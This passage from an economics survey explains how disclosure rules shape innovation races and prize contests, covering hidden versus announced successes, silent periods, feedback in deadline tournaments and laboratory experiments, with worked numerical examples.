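In *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025), harm can also arise when one firm publishes more of its failures than the other. The more secretive firm learns from its rival's failures as well as its own, so it can safely keep testing until the rival is confident enough to launch. Its profit comes from this period of safe testing, which ends sooner under a rule that makes both firms publish more.

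For example, suppose the launch costs 60 instead of 70. If one firm publishes none of its failures and the other publishes half, their joint profit is 3.3. A new rule that makes the first firm publish half and the second publish all lowers it to 2.7. But if the slower firm also earns 20 from a good product, the same rule raises their joint profit from 23.3 to 23.7. Both firms are then in less of a hurry, and each has usually found any flaw itself by the time it launches.

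Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policymakers should make competition less winner-takes-all before requiring firms to disclose more. They note that some races are already milder than their basic model assumes. By one estimate, molecular biology papers that lose a race to publish get only 20% fewer citations than the winners. If firms could agree on when to launch, sharing their failures would always help.

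### How drug developers respond to a rival's failure

Drug development is a good place to test whether firms learn from each other's failures, because regulators in the United States and Europe require companies to report the results of their clinical trials. A rival's failure should make a company less likely to lose the race, which is a reason to continue. But if the company's own drug works in a similar way, that drug is also more likely to fail, which is a reason to stop.

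According to Bobtcheff and colleagues, Krieger (2021) found in *Trials and Terminations* that pharmaceutical companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival with a similar technology left the race. The bad news about the technology therefore outweighed the advantage of facing less competition.

This fits the assumption in all these models that one firm's failure is evidence about another's project. It also suggests that a company gains from hiding a failure only if it wants its rivals to keep spending on the same technology, as in Akcigit and Liu's model. A company that has failed and moved on to another disease might not care whether they do.

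Krieger's result comes from clinical trials, the part of drug development where rivals' failures are easiest to see. Akcigit and Liu's hidden dead ends may still be common at earlier stages, because companies test many compounds before any trial in patients, and the reporting rules for clinical trials do not cover that work. Krieger's result also does not show whether the companies were right to drop their projects. Some might have succeeded, since two drugs that use a similar technology can still differ in dose, side effects or the patients they help.

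## Prize contests for a fixed goal: announcing or hiding successes

In a patent race each firm decides what to reveal, but the sponsor of a prize contest can often decide for all entrants, because they submit their work to the sponsor and not to each other. In 2006 Netflix offered \$1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, and a team eventually won. The Heritage Prize offered \$3 million for a sufficiently accurate prediction of hospital readmissions, and after two years none of its roughly 13,000 participants had reached the target. In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare use these two cases to show that entrants may not know whether a contest's goal is feasible.

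Sponsors usually give the whole prize to the first entrant that succeeds. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, asked whether this is the best way to obtain an innovation that may not be feasible. They compared public contests, where the sponsor announces every success immediately, with hidden ones, where it announces nothing until the end. Announcing successes and giving the winner the whole prize are each the best choice given the other. But a sponsor can sometimes do better by both hiding successes and splitting the prize.

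### Two entrants, two attempts

Halac and colleagues explain this with a two-period contest. Two entrants can each make one attempt per period, and the sponsor gains nothing from a second success. Suppose the prize is 40, an attempt costs 6, and the goal has an 80% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, each attempt succeeds 70% of the time. Entrants that succeed in the same period split the prize, so if both try, an entrant that succeeds can expect 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26. The first attempt is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 26 = 14.6, which is more than it costs, so both entrants make it.

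In 200 of 1,000 such contests, the goal is infeasible and both entrants fail. It is feasible in the other 800, and both fail in 72 of those. If the sponsor announces that both have failed, the entrants know they are in one of these 272 contests, so the chance that the goal is feasible is 72/272, or 26%. A second attempt is then worth 72/272 × 0.7 × 26 = 4.8, less than its cost.

If the sponsor announces nothing, an entrant that has failed knows only about its own failure. A given entrant fails in 440 of the 1,000 contests. In 168 of these its rival has succeeded, so the goal must be feasible, and under equal sharing half the prize is still available. A second attempt is then worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. In the other 272 its rival has failed too, and a second attempt is worth 4.8, as before. The average over the 440 contests is 8.3, so the entrant tries again.

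Hiding successes doesn't help if the winner takes the whole prize. In the 168 contests where the rival has succeeded, a second attempt is worth nothing. This lowers the average value of a second attempt to 3.0, and the entrant stops. Sharing the prize doesn't help either if successes are public. An entrant would then try again after its rival succeeded, when the sponsor already has what it wants, but a second attempt after both had failed would still be worth only 4.8. Sharing the prize and announcing successes also tempts entrants to let their rivals go first. In this example, an entrant that skipped its first attempt to see how its rival did would lose only about 0.3.

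Hiding successes works because an entrant that has failed cannot tell whether its rival succeeded or also failed. The sponsor wants a second attempt only if both have failed. If the rival succeeded, the goal is feasible and the entrant could still win a share of the prize. Because the entrant cannot rule this out, it has a reason to try again even when both have failed.

The figure of 4.8 assumes that the rival also tries again. If the rival were sure to stop, a second attempt would be worth 7.4, and an entrant would go on alone. After a public joint failure, the entrants therefore don't give up entirely. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each tries again 54% of the time. With that correction, the four contests compare as follows:

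| Contest | Value of a second attempt if the rival, having failed too, would also try again | What an entrant that has failed does | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, winner-takes-all | 4.8 after a joint failure, 0 after the rival's success | Tries again 54% of the time after a joint failure | 77.2% |
| Public, equal sharing | 4.8 after a joint failure, 14 after the rival's success | As above, and always after the rival's success | 77.2% |
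| Hidden, winner-takes-all | 3.0 | Stops | 72.8% |
| Hidden, equal sharing | 8.3 | Tries again | 79.4% |

The entrants bear the cost of the higher chance of success. In a third of hidden equal-sharing contests, one entrant makes a second attempt after the other has succeeded. Compared with the public winner-takes-all contest, the extra attempts raise the chance of success by 2.1 percentage points and cost 3.5 on average, or about 166 per additional success. A sponsor that does not bear these costs can ignore them. Halac and colleagues note that even someone who counts them may prefer the hidden contest, provided the innovation is worth much more than the available prize. In this example, it would have to be worth more than four times the prize.

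### When to hide successes

With two entrants, there is a simple test for whether hiding and sharing is better. Let $\lambda$ be the chance of success, $w$ the prize and $c$ the cost. The hidden equal-sharing contest is better if

$$\frac{\lambda w}{2} > c,$$

which means that an entrant would still try if it knew that its rival had succeeded and that it could win only half the prize. In the example, 14 is more than 6.

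The test comes from Halac and colleagues' main model, in which entrants work continuously and can stop at any time, $\lambda$ is a hazard rate and $c$ a cost per unit of time. In a public winner-takes-all contest, entrants stop when the probability of feasibility falls to $c/\lambda w$, the point at which a lone firm would also quit. In a hidden equal-sharing contest, they stop at the time $T$ that satisfies

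$$\frac{1+e^{-\lambda T}}{2}\cdot\frac{p_0e^{-\lambda T}}{p_0e^{-\lambda T}+1-p_0}=\frac{c}{\lambda w},$$

where $p_0$ is the initial probability of feasibility. The first fraction is the share of the prize that a successful entrant can expect, and the second is the probability of feasibility after its own failures alone. Hiding thus keeps an entrant more optimistic but lowers its expected reward. The table shows a case that favours hiding and one that doesn't, both with a hazard rate of 1 a year and a cost of 1 a year:

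| | Prize of 4, 50% likely to be feasible | Prize of 1.5, 90% likely to be feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Public winner-takes-all: entrants stop after | 6.6 months | 9.0 months |
| Public winner-takes-all: chance of success | 33% | 70% |
| Hidden equal sharing: entrants stop after | 8.3 months | 6.4 months |
| Hidden equal sharing: chance of success | 38% | 59% |

If the goal were certain to be feasible, the public winner-takes-all contest would always be best, because an entrant would learn nothing discouraging from a rival's failure. The same is true if the entrants' approaches are so different that one's failure is no evidence about the other's chances.

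With more than two entrants, the sponsor may do best to announce successes only after a certain number of them. That number is the most equal shares the prize can be split into while each share still justifies the effort. With a prize of 4.5 in the example above, a quarter of the prize is worth a year's cost and a fifth is not, so the sponsor should stay silent until four entrants have succeeded. Halac and colleagues proved that this policy is best if earlier successes never earn less than later ones, the sponsor sends all entrants the same messages, and it does not randomise what it discloses.

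As in Awaya and Krishna's race, adding entrants to a public winner-takes-all contest doesn't change the chance of success. Adding them to a hidden contest can raise it. In one of Halac and colleagues' examples, where the goal is 95% likely to be feasible, the best number of entrants for a hidden contest is three. The chance of success is then 94.8%, compared with 93.2% in the public contest.

A sponsor can keep successes hidden only if entrants do not announce them. In the two-period example, an entrant that has succeeded has no reason to tell its rival, because the news would raise the value of the rival's second attempt from 8.3 to 14, and the successful entrant could lose half the prize. Entrants have no reason to announce a success whenever an equal share of the prize among all the entrants would justify the effort. If the share is smaller, a successful entrant may want to reveal its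 success to discourage the others, as the leader does in a race where nobody doubts that the goal is feasible.

Some government purchasing resembles a hidden contest with a shared prize. In 2007 the United States Marine Corps asked companies for a new mine-resistant vehicle, which it would judge by testing. Five of the seven companies failed the initial tests, and the other two received orders. Agencies usually split contracts between companies to secure their supply, but Halac and colleagues argue that splitting them can also make companies more willing to invest.

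Halac and colleagues make a similar argument about the first-inventor patent rule that the United States dropped in 2013. The rule let inventors delay filing, and disputes over who came first often ended in a shared licence. When feasibility is uncertain, this may have produced more innovation than a system in which early filing makes every success public and everyone else draws conclusions from the lack of filings. This favours the old rule, but they set aside other considerations, such as what inventors can build on once a patent is public.

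### Silent periods

In Halac and colleagues' contest, the sponsor needs a single success and doesn't mind waiting. If the contest hides successes, the sponsor has to wait until the deadline, even if someone succeeds on the first day. Bimpikis and colleagues study a two-stage contest in which only the first stage may be infeasible and the sponsor is in more of a hurry. Their sponsor sees every breakthrough and can pay an award for completing the first stage as well as a final prize.

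Let $\lambda$ and $\mu$ be the hazard rates of the two stages at full effort. If progress is public and neither entrant has a breakthrough, the probability $p$ that the first stage is feasible falls at the rate $2\lambda p(1-p)$, as in the drug race whose first stage may be impossible. If progress is private, it falls at the rate

$$p(1-p)(\lambda+\mu q),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the rival has completed the first stage if it is feasible. An entrant then counts only its own failures and the much weaker evidence that its rival has not won the whole contest. Suppose the first stage takes a year on average, the second takes four, and the first stage is 80% likely to be feasible. After a year without a breakthrough, an entrant's estimate is 35% if progress is public and 57% if it is private.

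Entrants therefore give up later under secrecy, which makes the project more likely to succeed. But an entrant may also give up without knowing that its rival has solved the first stage, leaving the rival to finish alone. If the sponsor announces breakthroughs and the final prize is large enough to keep the trailing entrant in the contest, both entrants work until one wins. Bimpikis and colleagues proved that, for the same expected spending on prizes, secrecy makes completion more likely and disclosure makes it faster.

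Their alternative is a silent period, in which the sponsor announces nothing until a set date and then reveals any breakthroughs so far. Entrants stay optimistic until that date, and if one has succeeded, the other learns of it before giving up. The table compares the three policies for the project above. Research costs 1 a year, nobody discounts the future, and the sponsor pays out 4.87 on average under each policy. The lowest final prize that keeps a follower in the contest is 6.

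| Policy | Award for the first stage | Final prize | Entrants without a breakthrough or news of one stop after | Chance of completion | Average time if completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce breakthroughs at once | 1.30 | 6 | 10.8 months | 66.7% | 2.72 years |
| Announce nothing | None | 6.77 | 13.7 months | 71.9% | 3.42 years |
| Silent period of 12.3 months | 0.98 | 6 | 12.3 months | 69.7% | 2.75 years |

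Compared with immediate announcements, the silent period delays completion by 11 days and raises the chance of completion by three percentage points. Compared with secrecy, it brings completion forward by eight months and lowers the chance by about two points. A sponsor would prefer it to secrecy if each year of delay reduced the innovation's value to the sponsor by more than about 6%. Bimpikis and colleagues proved that a silent period of the right length is always better than immediate disclosure when the final prize is just large enough to keep followers in the contest. They also proved that it is better than secrecy only when the second stage is very long and the first is sufficiently unlikely to be feasible.

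The award for the first stage also gives entrants a reason to report their breakthroughs. In the example, an entrant that hides its breakthrough may see its rival give up at the end of the silent period, which makes the entrant's position worth 2. If the rival learns of the breakthrough and stays, the position is worth 1.2. An award of 0.8 is always enough to cover the difference, and the sponsor pays 0.98. Song and Zhao's firms hide late successes for the same reason, but they have no sponsor to buy the information.

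Netflix's contest had a public leaderboard and paid an annual progress prize. Most teams posted their results just before the annual deadline, so the contest had silent periods even though its rules did not require them. The programming contests run by the software company MathWorks have an official silent period. Entrants work in "darkness" at first and can see each other's work later.

### Updates at random times

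When everyone knows that the goal is feasible, a sponsor hides progress to stop entrants who are behind from quitting, but a long silence also slows entrants down. Bimpikis and colleagues suggested a series of silent periods and announcing the standings after each one. If nobody has had a breakthrough, the entrants learn that they are level and start afresh.

*Dynamic Development Contests*, by Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, finds a better policy for a sponsor with a limited budget. Suppose each of two stages takes a year on average at full effort, and research costs 1 a year. A follower that can see it is behind needs a prize of at least 3 to stay, but the sponsor has only 2.5. With this prize, an entrant without a breakthrough works at full effort as long as it puts the chance that its rival has one at 50% or less. If the sponsor says nothing, the entrant's estimate reaches 50% after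 a year, and it then halves its effort.

In Khorasani and colleagues' policy, the sponsor says nothing for the first year. After that it checks on the entrants at random times, once a year on average, and immediately announces any breakthrough it finds. Each day without an announcement slightly reassures an entrant, because a check that day could have revealed a rival's breakthrough. This reassurance offsets the entrant's growing suspicion that the rival has succeeded, and keeps the estimated chance of that at exactly 50%. Checking less often would let the suspicion grow, while checking more often would reveal more leads than necessary and cause more trailing entrants to quit.

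Working through the model with these numbers gives the following times:

| Policy | Average time until one entrant wins |
|---|---|
| Announce breakthroughs at once | 18.0 months |
| Announce nothing | 16.2 months |
| Announce the standings every 12 months | 15.9 months |
| Announce each breakthrough 9.6 months later | 15.6 months |
| Say nothing for 12 months, then check at random times | 15.4 months |
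| Both entrants at full effort throughout | 15.0 months |

Most of the gain comes from not announcing breakthroughs immediately. Random checks save another three to four weeks compared with never announcing them. They also work better than a fixed delay, even though they keep a breakthrough hidden for longer on average. Under a fixed delay, an entrant that makes a breakthrough knows that its rival will keep working for months before hearing of it. A breakthrough is worth more to the entrant under random checks because the rival might hear of it the next day and quit, so the entrant is willing to work for one despite the longer average delay.

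Bimpikis and colleagues, by contrast, found that disclosing breakthroughs on a preset date beats disclosing them at a constant random rate when feasibility is in doubt and the second stage is very long. That is because, if a breakthrough could be announced at any moment, silence suggests that nobody has made one. This encourages an entrant worried about being behind, but discourages one that doubts whether the stage can be completed.

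A more flexible prize can make hiding unnecessary. Khorasani and colleagues show that the sponsor could announce every breakthrough and pay the winner 2 if its rival has not completed the first stage and 3 if it has. Both entrants then work at full effort throughout. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the sponsor pays 2.5 on average. The sponsor therefore needs to control information only if its budget limits every payment to 2.5, not just the average payment.

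### A test with poker chips

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested Halac and colleagues' two-period contest with 56 participants, most of them undergraduates, at the University of Alaska Anchorage. The prize was \$40, an attempt cost \$6 and the goal was feasible 80% of the time, as in the example above. To make an attempt, a participant drew a chip from a bag of 20, and a green chip was a success. If the goal was infeasible, all the chips were black. Each participant made decisions for all four types of contest and five chances of success. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and played it out for money.

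The table shows the dollar value of a second attempt to an entrant that had failed, assuming that its rival would also try again if it had failed too. In theory, entrants try again if this value is above $6.

| Chance of success per attempt | Public winner-takes-all, after a joint failure | Hidden winner-takes-all | Hidden equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.06 | 4.92 | 5.86 |
| 50% | 7.50 | 5.00 | 8.33 |
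| 75% | 3.75 | 2.34 | 7.97 |

As the main prediction stated, when the chance of success was 75%, participants were 60 percentage points more likely to try again after a joint failure in a hidden equal-sharing contest than in a public winner-takes-all contest. Also as predicted, many participants tried to copy a rival's success when the sponsor announced successes and split the prize. Deck and Kimbrough concluded that the hidden equal-sharing contest encouraged the most innovation.

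At a 25% chance of success, the public winner-takes-all contest did no better than the other contest, although theory had predicted it would. This was a weak test because the prediction depended on differences of a few cents, so a participant who disliked risk only slightly would have stopped in either contest.

The prediction for hidden winner-takes-all contests, that participants would never try again after a failure, failed more clearly, because many did. With a 75% chance of success, they tried again about 43 percentage points more often than in the public contest, so hiding successes helped the sponsor even without sharing. They probably did so because they did not consider that their rival might already have taken the prize. Someone who had failed once and thought only about their own failure would have put the chance of feasibility at 50% and valued another attempt at \$9.40 instead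 of \$2.34. Publicly announcing that both had failed would have corrected this mistake by lowering the estimate to 20%.

When successes were hidden, sharing still made participants about 14 percentage points more likely to try again at a 50% chance of success and 16 points more likely at 75%. Deck and Kimbrough therefore recommend private disclosure in more cases than the theory supports. However, participants made all their decisions before seeing any results, so they could not learn from losing to a rival who had already won. Companies that enter contests regularly might be harder to fool.

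### A test with puzzles

Mostagir and colleagues tested the two-stage contest with 360 students in 528 contests. Each stage was a knapsack problem, in which a player has to choose items worth at least a given total without exceeding a weight limit. These problems are hard, and a player who fails cannot easily tell whether a solution exists. The first player to solve both puzzles won \$5. Players could quit at any time and solve an easier puzzle for \$1, but those still competing when their rival won got nothing.

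The first puzzle had no solution in 0%, 20% or 40% of contests, and players knew which rate applied, while the second puzzle always had a solution. The experimenters either showed players at once when a rival finished the first puzzle, told them nothing until someone won, or told them the standings once, at a time announced in advance. They matched players of similar skill.

When the first puzzle was certain to have a solution, players who could see their rival's progress were 17 percentage points more likely to quit than players who could not. Of those who quit, 96% were behind. The models predict this discouragement effect. It did not change whether at least one player finished the first puzzle, because most players quit only after their rival had finished it.

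Doubt about feasibility increased quitting too, mainly among players who could not see their rival. The rest of Mostagir and colleagues' main results come from 106 contests with a 40% risk of an impossible first puzzle, in which the puzzle did in fact have a solution. Differences are in percentage points, compared with secrecy:

| Outcome | Visible progress | Silent period |
|---|---|---|
| A player quits the first puzzle | No difference | 18 lower |
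| At least one player finishes the first puzzle | 12 higher | 15 higher |
| Both finish it, if at least one does | 28 lower | No significant difference |

Someone was more likely to finish the first puzzle when progress was visible, but once someone had, both players were more likely to stay in the contest when progress was secret. Both results are the opposite of what the theory predicted, although the 12-point difference was only marginally significant. Mostagir and colleagues found no sign of the encouragement effect. They suggest that players also took a rival's success as evidence that the rival was more skilled.

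Followers may have quit because the \$5 prize was too small. In the model, a follower stays only if the final prize is large enough. A player whose rival has finished the first puzzle knows that it has a solution, and so faces the same choice as a follower in a contest where a solution was certain from the start. Many followers in those contests quit, so \$5 was apparently too little for many players. The result therefore counts against the encouragement effect at this prize but does not show what would happen at a larger one.

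It is harder to explain why hiding progress did not make it more likely that someone finished the first puzzle. In the model, players who can see each other's progress should get discouraged sooner, because they know when their rival is stuck too. The players may instead have taken a stuck rival as a sign that they could still win. If so, they were right about the competition but overlooked what the rival's failure implied about the puzzle.

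The prediction that a silent period would do best was more successful. The silent period reduced quitting compared with both other policies. Someone was as likely to finish the first puzzle as when progress was visible, and both players were as likely to stay in the contest as under secrecy. But the advantage over secrecy is not very secure, because the 18-point drop in quitting is significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons. The silent period made little or no difference when the first puzzle was certain to have a solution or had only a 20% chance of being unsolvable.

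The length of the silent period also mattered. The experimenters recorded how long the faster player took to finish the first puzzle under secrecy, then set the announcement at a time by which 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of those players had finished. Players quit less often with the 50% and 60% times than with the 80% time, by 19 and 25 percentage points, while the 70% time was no better than the 80% time. These comparisons come from only 35 contests. They suggest that a sponsor should reveal the standings at about the time a typical leader would have made its breakthrough, which the sponsor can estimate only if it has run similar contests before.

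## Contests with a deadline: showing or hiding the standings

Many contests set a deadline instead of a goal, and the best entry on that date wins. For example, a city may choose the best of several designs for a bridge, and the website Kaggle runs contests in which the most accurate predictions win. The sponsor usually has some idea of how the entrants are doing before the deadline and must decide whether to tell them.

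Suppose the sponsor of a six-month contest publishes the scores after three months. Publishing them changes what entrants do afterwards, because they now know whether the contest is close. It also changes what they do beforehand, because each knows that its rival will see its score and may react. Aoyagi (2010), in *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, calls the first the ex post effect and the second the strategic effect.

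### Close contests and lopsided ones

In Aoyagi's model, two entrants choose how hard to work in each half of the contest. An entrant's score in each half is its effort plus luck, and the higher total wins a prize worth 1. Only the sponsor sees the scores at half-time, and it commits in advance to a rule for what it will announce about the gap between them. In the second half, each entrant's effort $a$ satisfies

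$$c'(a) = E[\phi(x)\mid\text{announcement}].$$

Here $c'(a)$ is the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost of working a little harder, $x$ is the gap at half-time, and $\phi(x)$ is how much a little extra effort raises an entrant's chance of winning at that gap. If luck follows a bell curve, $\phi$ is highest when the scores are level and falls towards zero as the gap grows, so entrants work hardest in a close contest.

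The leader and the follower work equally hard, unlike in a race with stages. Extra effort changes the result only if the two totals would otherwise have been almost level at the deadline, and the chance of that is the same for both entrants. A wide gap therefore makes both work less hard, by the same amount.

Showing the standings raises effort in close contests and lowers it in lopsided ones. Suppose half of all contests are close at half-time, with $\phi$ equal to 0.8, and half are lopsided, with $\phi$ equal to 0.2. Entrants that hear nothing go by the average, 0.5. The table shows their second-half effort for three kinds of cost:

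| Marginal cost of effort | Shown: close contest | Shown: lopsided contest | Shown: average | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ (rises faster and faster) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| $a$ (rises steadily) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\sqrt{a}$ (rises more and more slowly) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

When the marginal cost of effort rises at an increasing rate, entrants who see the standings add little effort if the contest is close and cut a lot if it is lopsided. Aoyagi proved that hiding the standings then produces more effort than any other policy, and showing them in full produces the least. When marginal cost rises at a decreasing rate, showing the standings in full produces the most effort and hiding them produces the least. When it rises at a constant rate, as in Kocourek's cost formula, the policy does not affect effort. These results hold for equilibria in which both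 entrants behave alike, and they require luck to have a large enough effect on the scores.

It is hard to know which case applies to a given contest. An entrant working alone probably faces a marginal cost that rises at an increasing rate, because hours in the day are limited, and this favours hiding the standings. A company that can hire more people or rent more computers may be closer to the other cases. Aoyagi notes that economists have no general agreement on the shape of marginal cost, so the theory gives a sponsor a condition to check rather than a recommendation.

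The strategic effect cancels out in this model. Extra work in the first half widens an entrant's lead if it is ahead, which makes its rival relax, but narrows the gap if it is behind, which makes its rival work harder. Both outcomes are equally likely when the entrants start level, so neither gains by trying to influence the report, and first-half effort is the same under every policy.

A sponsor can also show the standings only some of the time. Aoyagi found that announcing the gap between competitors only when it is small works better than always announcing it, if marginal cost rises at an increasing rate at low effort and at a decreasing rate at high effort. According to *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, the date of a single progress report affects how much the report raises or lowers total effort, but not which of the two it does. The effect is largest when the report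 comes after the halfway point.

This depends on the sponsor keeping to its rule. A sponsor that could announce anything would always say that the contest was close, so entrants would ignore its announcements. Aoyagi suggests that an employer running a promotion contest could leave the reports to a personnel department, which gains nothing from the workers' effort.

### When scores reveal ability

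Entrants may not know how good they are, and they can learn about that from a score, as well as about the gap. Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, added unknown ability to this kind of contest. Aoyagi's conclusions still hold if ability adds a fixed amount to an entrant's score, but they change if ability multiplies effort, so that an abler entrant produces more in an hour.

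A report on performance so far motivates the entrant that did well, because that entrant now expects each hour of work to produce more, and demotivates the one that did badly. This can help the sponsor. Suppose each entrant's output is its ability times its effort, and each sets its effort equal to its expected ability. If two entrants both expect an ability of 1, they produce 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 without a report. If a report leads them to expect abilities of 1.2 and 0.8, they produce 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08 for the same total effort, because the abler entrant does more of the work.

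The strategic effect no longer cancels out. An entrant that works harder before the report makes its rival's score look worse by comparison, and the rival may conclude that it has little ability and ease off. In equilibrium each entrant expects the other to do this, so neither is fooled, but an entrant that worked normally would look weak. Entrants therefore work harder in the first half if they know a report is coming.

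Ederer first assumed a kind of luck that makes extra effort equally valuable at any gap, so nobody relaxes when a contest becomes lopsided. Under that assumption, showing the standings always produces more output. He then let luck follow a bell curve and solved examples numerically, with an average ability of 1 and effort costs for which Aoyagi's model predicts no difference between showing and hiding the standings. In one example, an entrant 40 points ahead at half-time exerts an effort of about 12, and one 40 points behind exerts about 5. Showing the standings raised total output when the variance of ability was 1 but lowered it when the variance was 0.5. More variation in ability does not always favour showing the standings, since efforts can become too unequal.

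The entrants in Ederer's model know no more about their own ability than anyone else does. *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* finds that when entrants do know their own ability, weak ones prefer to look strong to discourage their rivals, and strong ones prefer to look weak so that their rivals think little effort is needed. In equilibrium, some entrants with different abilities produce the same first-stage result, so a rival learns less from it.

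Ederer also considered a sponsor that cannot lie about the scores but can decide, after seeing them, whether to publish them. It would like to publish only when the gap is small, but entrants take silence to mean that the gap is large, so the sponsor ends up revealing everything.

### Announcing only that everyone has failed

Goltsman and Mukherjee (2011), in *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments*, found that the best policy may be to disclose interim results only in some cases. In their model, each entrant either succeeds or fails at each stage, and the sponsor gets the most effort by announcing the interim results only if all the entrants have done badly.

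An example shows why. Suppose that in each half an entrant chooses its chance of success, $e$, at a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. The entrant with more successes wins a prize of 1, and a coin toss settles ties. Only the sponsor sees the first-half results. Solving this contest for three policies gives the following efforts per entrant:

| Policy | First half | Second half, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
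| Announce nothing | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.764 |
| Announce both results | 0.387 | 0.405 | 0.792 |
| Announce only that both have failed | 0.433 | 0.377 | 0.811 |

Entrants that know they are level exert effort of 0.5 in the second half, whereas a known leader exerts 0.2 and a known follower 0.4. Telling level entrants that they are level therefore raises their effort. But competing this hard is a burden, so if they also hear when both have succeeded, the prospect of a hard second half makes them less keen to succeed in the first place.

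If the sponsor announces only joint failures, an entrant that succeeds in the first half ensures a less intense second half, in which both entrants exert effort of 0.32. Entrants therefore work harder in the first half than under full disclosure, to avoid the more intense contest that follows two failures. They work slightly less in the second half, but the first-half gain is larger.

Aoyagi's model does not produce this result, and he suggests the difference arises because Goltsman and Mukherjee measure performance as success or failure. A sponsor that sees only whether each prototype works is closer to their case, while one that can score each entry numerically is closer to Aoyagi's.

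### Choosing the deadline and the prize as well

A sponsor can often choose when the contest ends, how to split the prize and what to reveal. In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2022) looked for the combination of these choices that gets the most work out of a fixed prize. In their main model, each entrant either works or doesn't, and work produces a success at a constant hazard rate, at most once per entrant. The sponsor values the work itself and uses successes as evidence of it, so it may want the contest to continue after someone succeeds. Unlike in Halac and colleagues' contests, everyone knows that success is possible.

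Any prize money that the entrants don't keep as profit must have gone on work. So if the sponsor always pays out the whole prize and the entrants only break even on average, no other contest with the same prize can produce more work.

Suppose two entrants compete for a \$15,000 prize, a month of work costs \$10,000, and each entrant succeeds at an average rate of once per month of work. The prize can then pay for at most 1.5 months of work. If the first success wins everything, then on average the contest lasts half a month, the two entrants together do one month of work, and they keep \$5,000 of the prize as profit.

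Ely and colleagues describe two designs that use the whole prize. One runs in cycles, which last about 33 days with these numbers. If anyone has succeeded by the end of a cycle, the sponsor splits the prize equally among those who have. Otherwise a new cycle starts. Entrants learn of their own success at once but learn about their rivals only at the end of a cycle.

An entrant that succeeds has a one-third chance of being the only one, so its expected prize is one-third of \$15,000 plus two-thirds of \$7,500, or \$10,000. At a success rate of 1 a month, its expected winnings from a month of work exactly equal the cost. If it heard halfway through that its rival had already succeeded, it could expect only \$7,500 for succeeding, and would stop.

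In the other design, the contest runs until a certain number of entrants have succeeded, and then a countdown begins during which one more can succeed. In the example, the countdown starts after one success and lasts 21 days, which gives the remaining entrant an even chance of succeeding. If it does, it gets \$10,000 and the earlier winner gets \$5,000. If it doesn't, the earlier winner gets the full \$15,000. An entrant that succeeds can therefore expect \$10,000, whether it succeeds first or during the countdown.

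| Contest | Total work by both entrants | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| First success takes everything | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |
| Cycles of 33 days, equal sharing | 1.5 months | 1.24 months |
| Second chance of 21 days | 1.5 months | 1.0 month |

Ely and colleagues proved that only second-chance contests get the most work from entrants in the shortest time. These contests avoid long periods when few entrants are still working. The Netflix contest was similar in that a final 30-day countdown began when a team first reached the target.

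These designs leave entrants with no profit, so a small rise in costs can keep everyone out. If a month of work cost \$10,500 instead of \$10,000, nobody in the example would enter. A sponsor unsure of entrants' costs would therefore have to offer more. Ely and colleagues found that a second-chance contest still gets the most work when entrants can succeed several times, when they have different success rates, and when the success rate rises as they gain experience.

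### When feedback doesn't change total spending

All the models so far involve luck. If the entrant that has spent more always wins instead, feedback may not change total spending. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, studied an auction in which two players bid in two rounds for a prize whose value both know. The higher total bid wins, but both players pay what they bid, just as competing firms cannot recover what they spend on research. Between the rounds, the sponsor tells each player something about the other's first bid, such as the exact amount or whether it reached a certain level.

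They proved that the players' expected total spending equals the value of the prize under each of these policies. The argument has three steps:

1. Money bid early counts exactly as much towards winning as money bid late. The only possible reason to bid early is to influence the rival.
2. Suppose the players bid 8 and 3 in the first round and both find out. The leader's advantage of 5 is worth exactly 5 to it in the second round, and the follower can expect nothing. After subtracting what they have already paid, each player is 3 worse off than if it had never bid.
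3. Either player could have avoided this loss by bidding nothing. In equilibrium at least one of them therefore bids nothing in the first round, and both expect to break even. Since the players keep none of the prize on average, they must spend all of it.

The same reasoning applies when the feedback is less exact, because a player that bids early chooses the smallest bid that produces the report it wants. The proof covers equilibria in which players do not randomise their first bids.

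Feedback can change how spending is split between players without changing the total. With two players and a prize of 20, if both bid nothing in the first round, each spends 10 on average. If one bids 10 and the other bids nothing but sees that bid, each has a one-half probability of bidding nothing more. The leader then spends 12.5 on average and wins 62.5% of the time, while the follower, discouraged by the early bid, spends 7.5.

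Goel and colleagues tested this with 180 undergraduates at New York University Abu Dhabi. Each student played 20 auctions for a prize of 20 dirhams, five under each of four feedback policies, against a new random opponent each time. The order of the policies varied between sessions. The sponsor's average revenue was as follows:

| What players learned about the rival's first bid | Average total spending (dirhams) | 95% confidence interval |
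|---|---|---|
| The exact amount | 21.4 | 20.7 to 22.2 |
| Whether it was at least 5 | 21.4 | 20.5 to 22.2 |
| Whether it was at least 10 | 21.5 | 20.8 to 22.3 |
| Whether it was higher or lower than their own | 21.7 | 20.9 to 22.5 |

Players spent 7–9% more than the prize was worth, and no policy differed significantly from another, though the intervals are wide enough that the policies could still differ by a few per cent. All four policies gave players some information. Players went without feedback only in five practice rounds, so the experiment does not compare showing the standings with hiding them.

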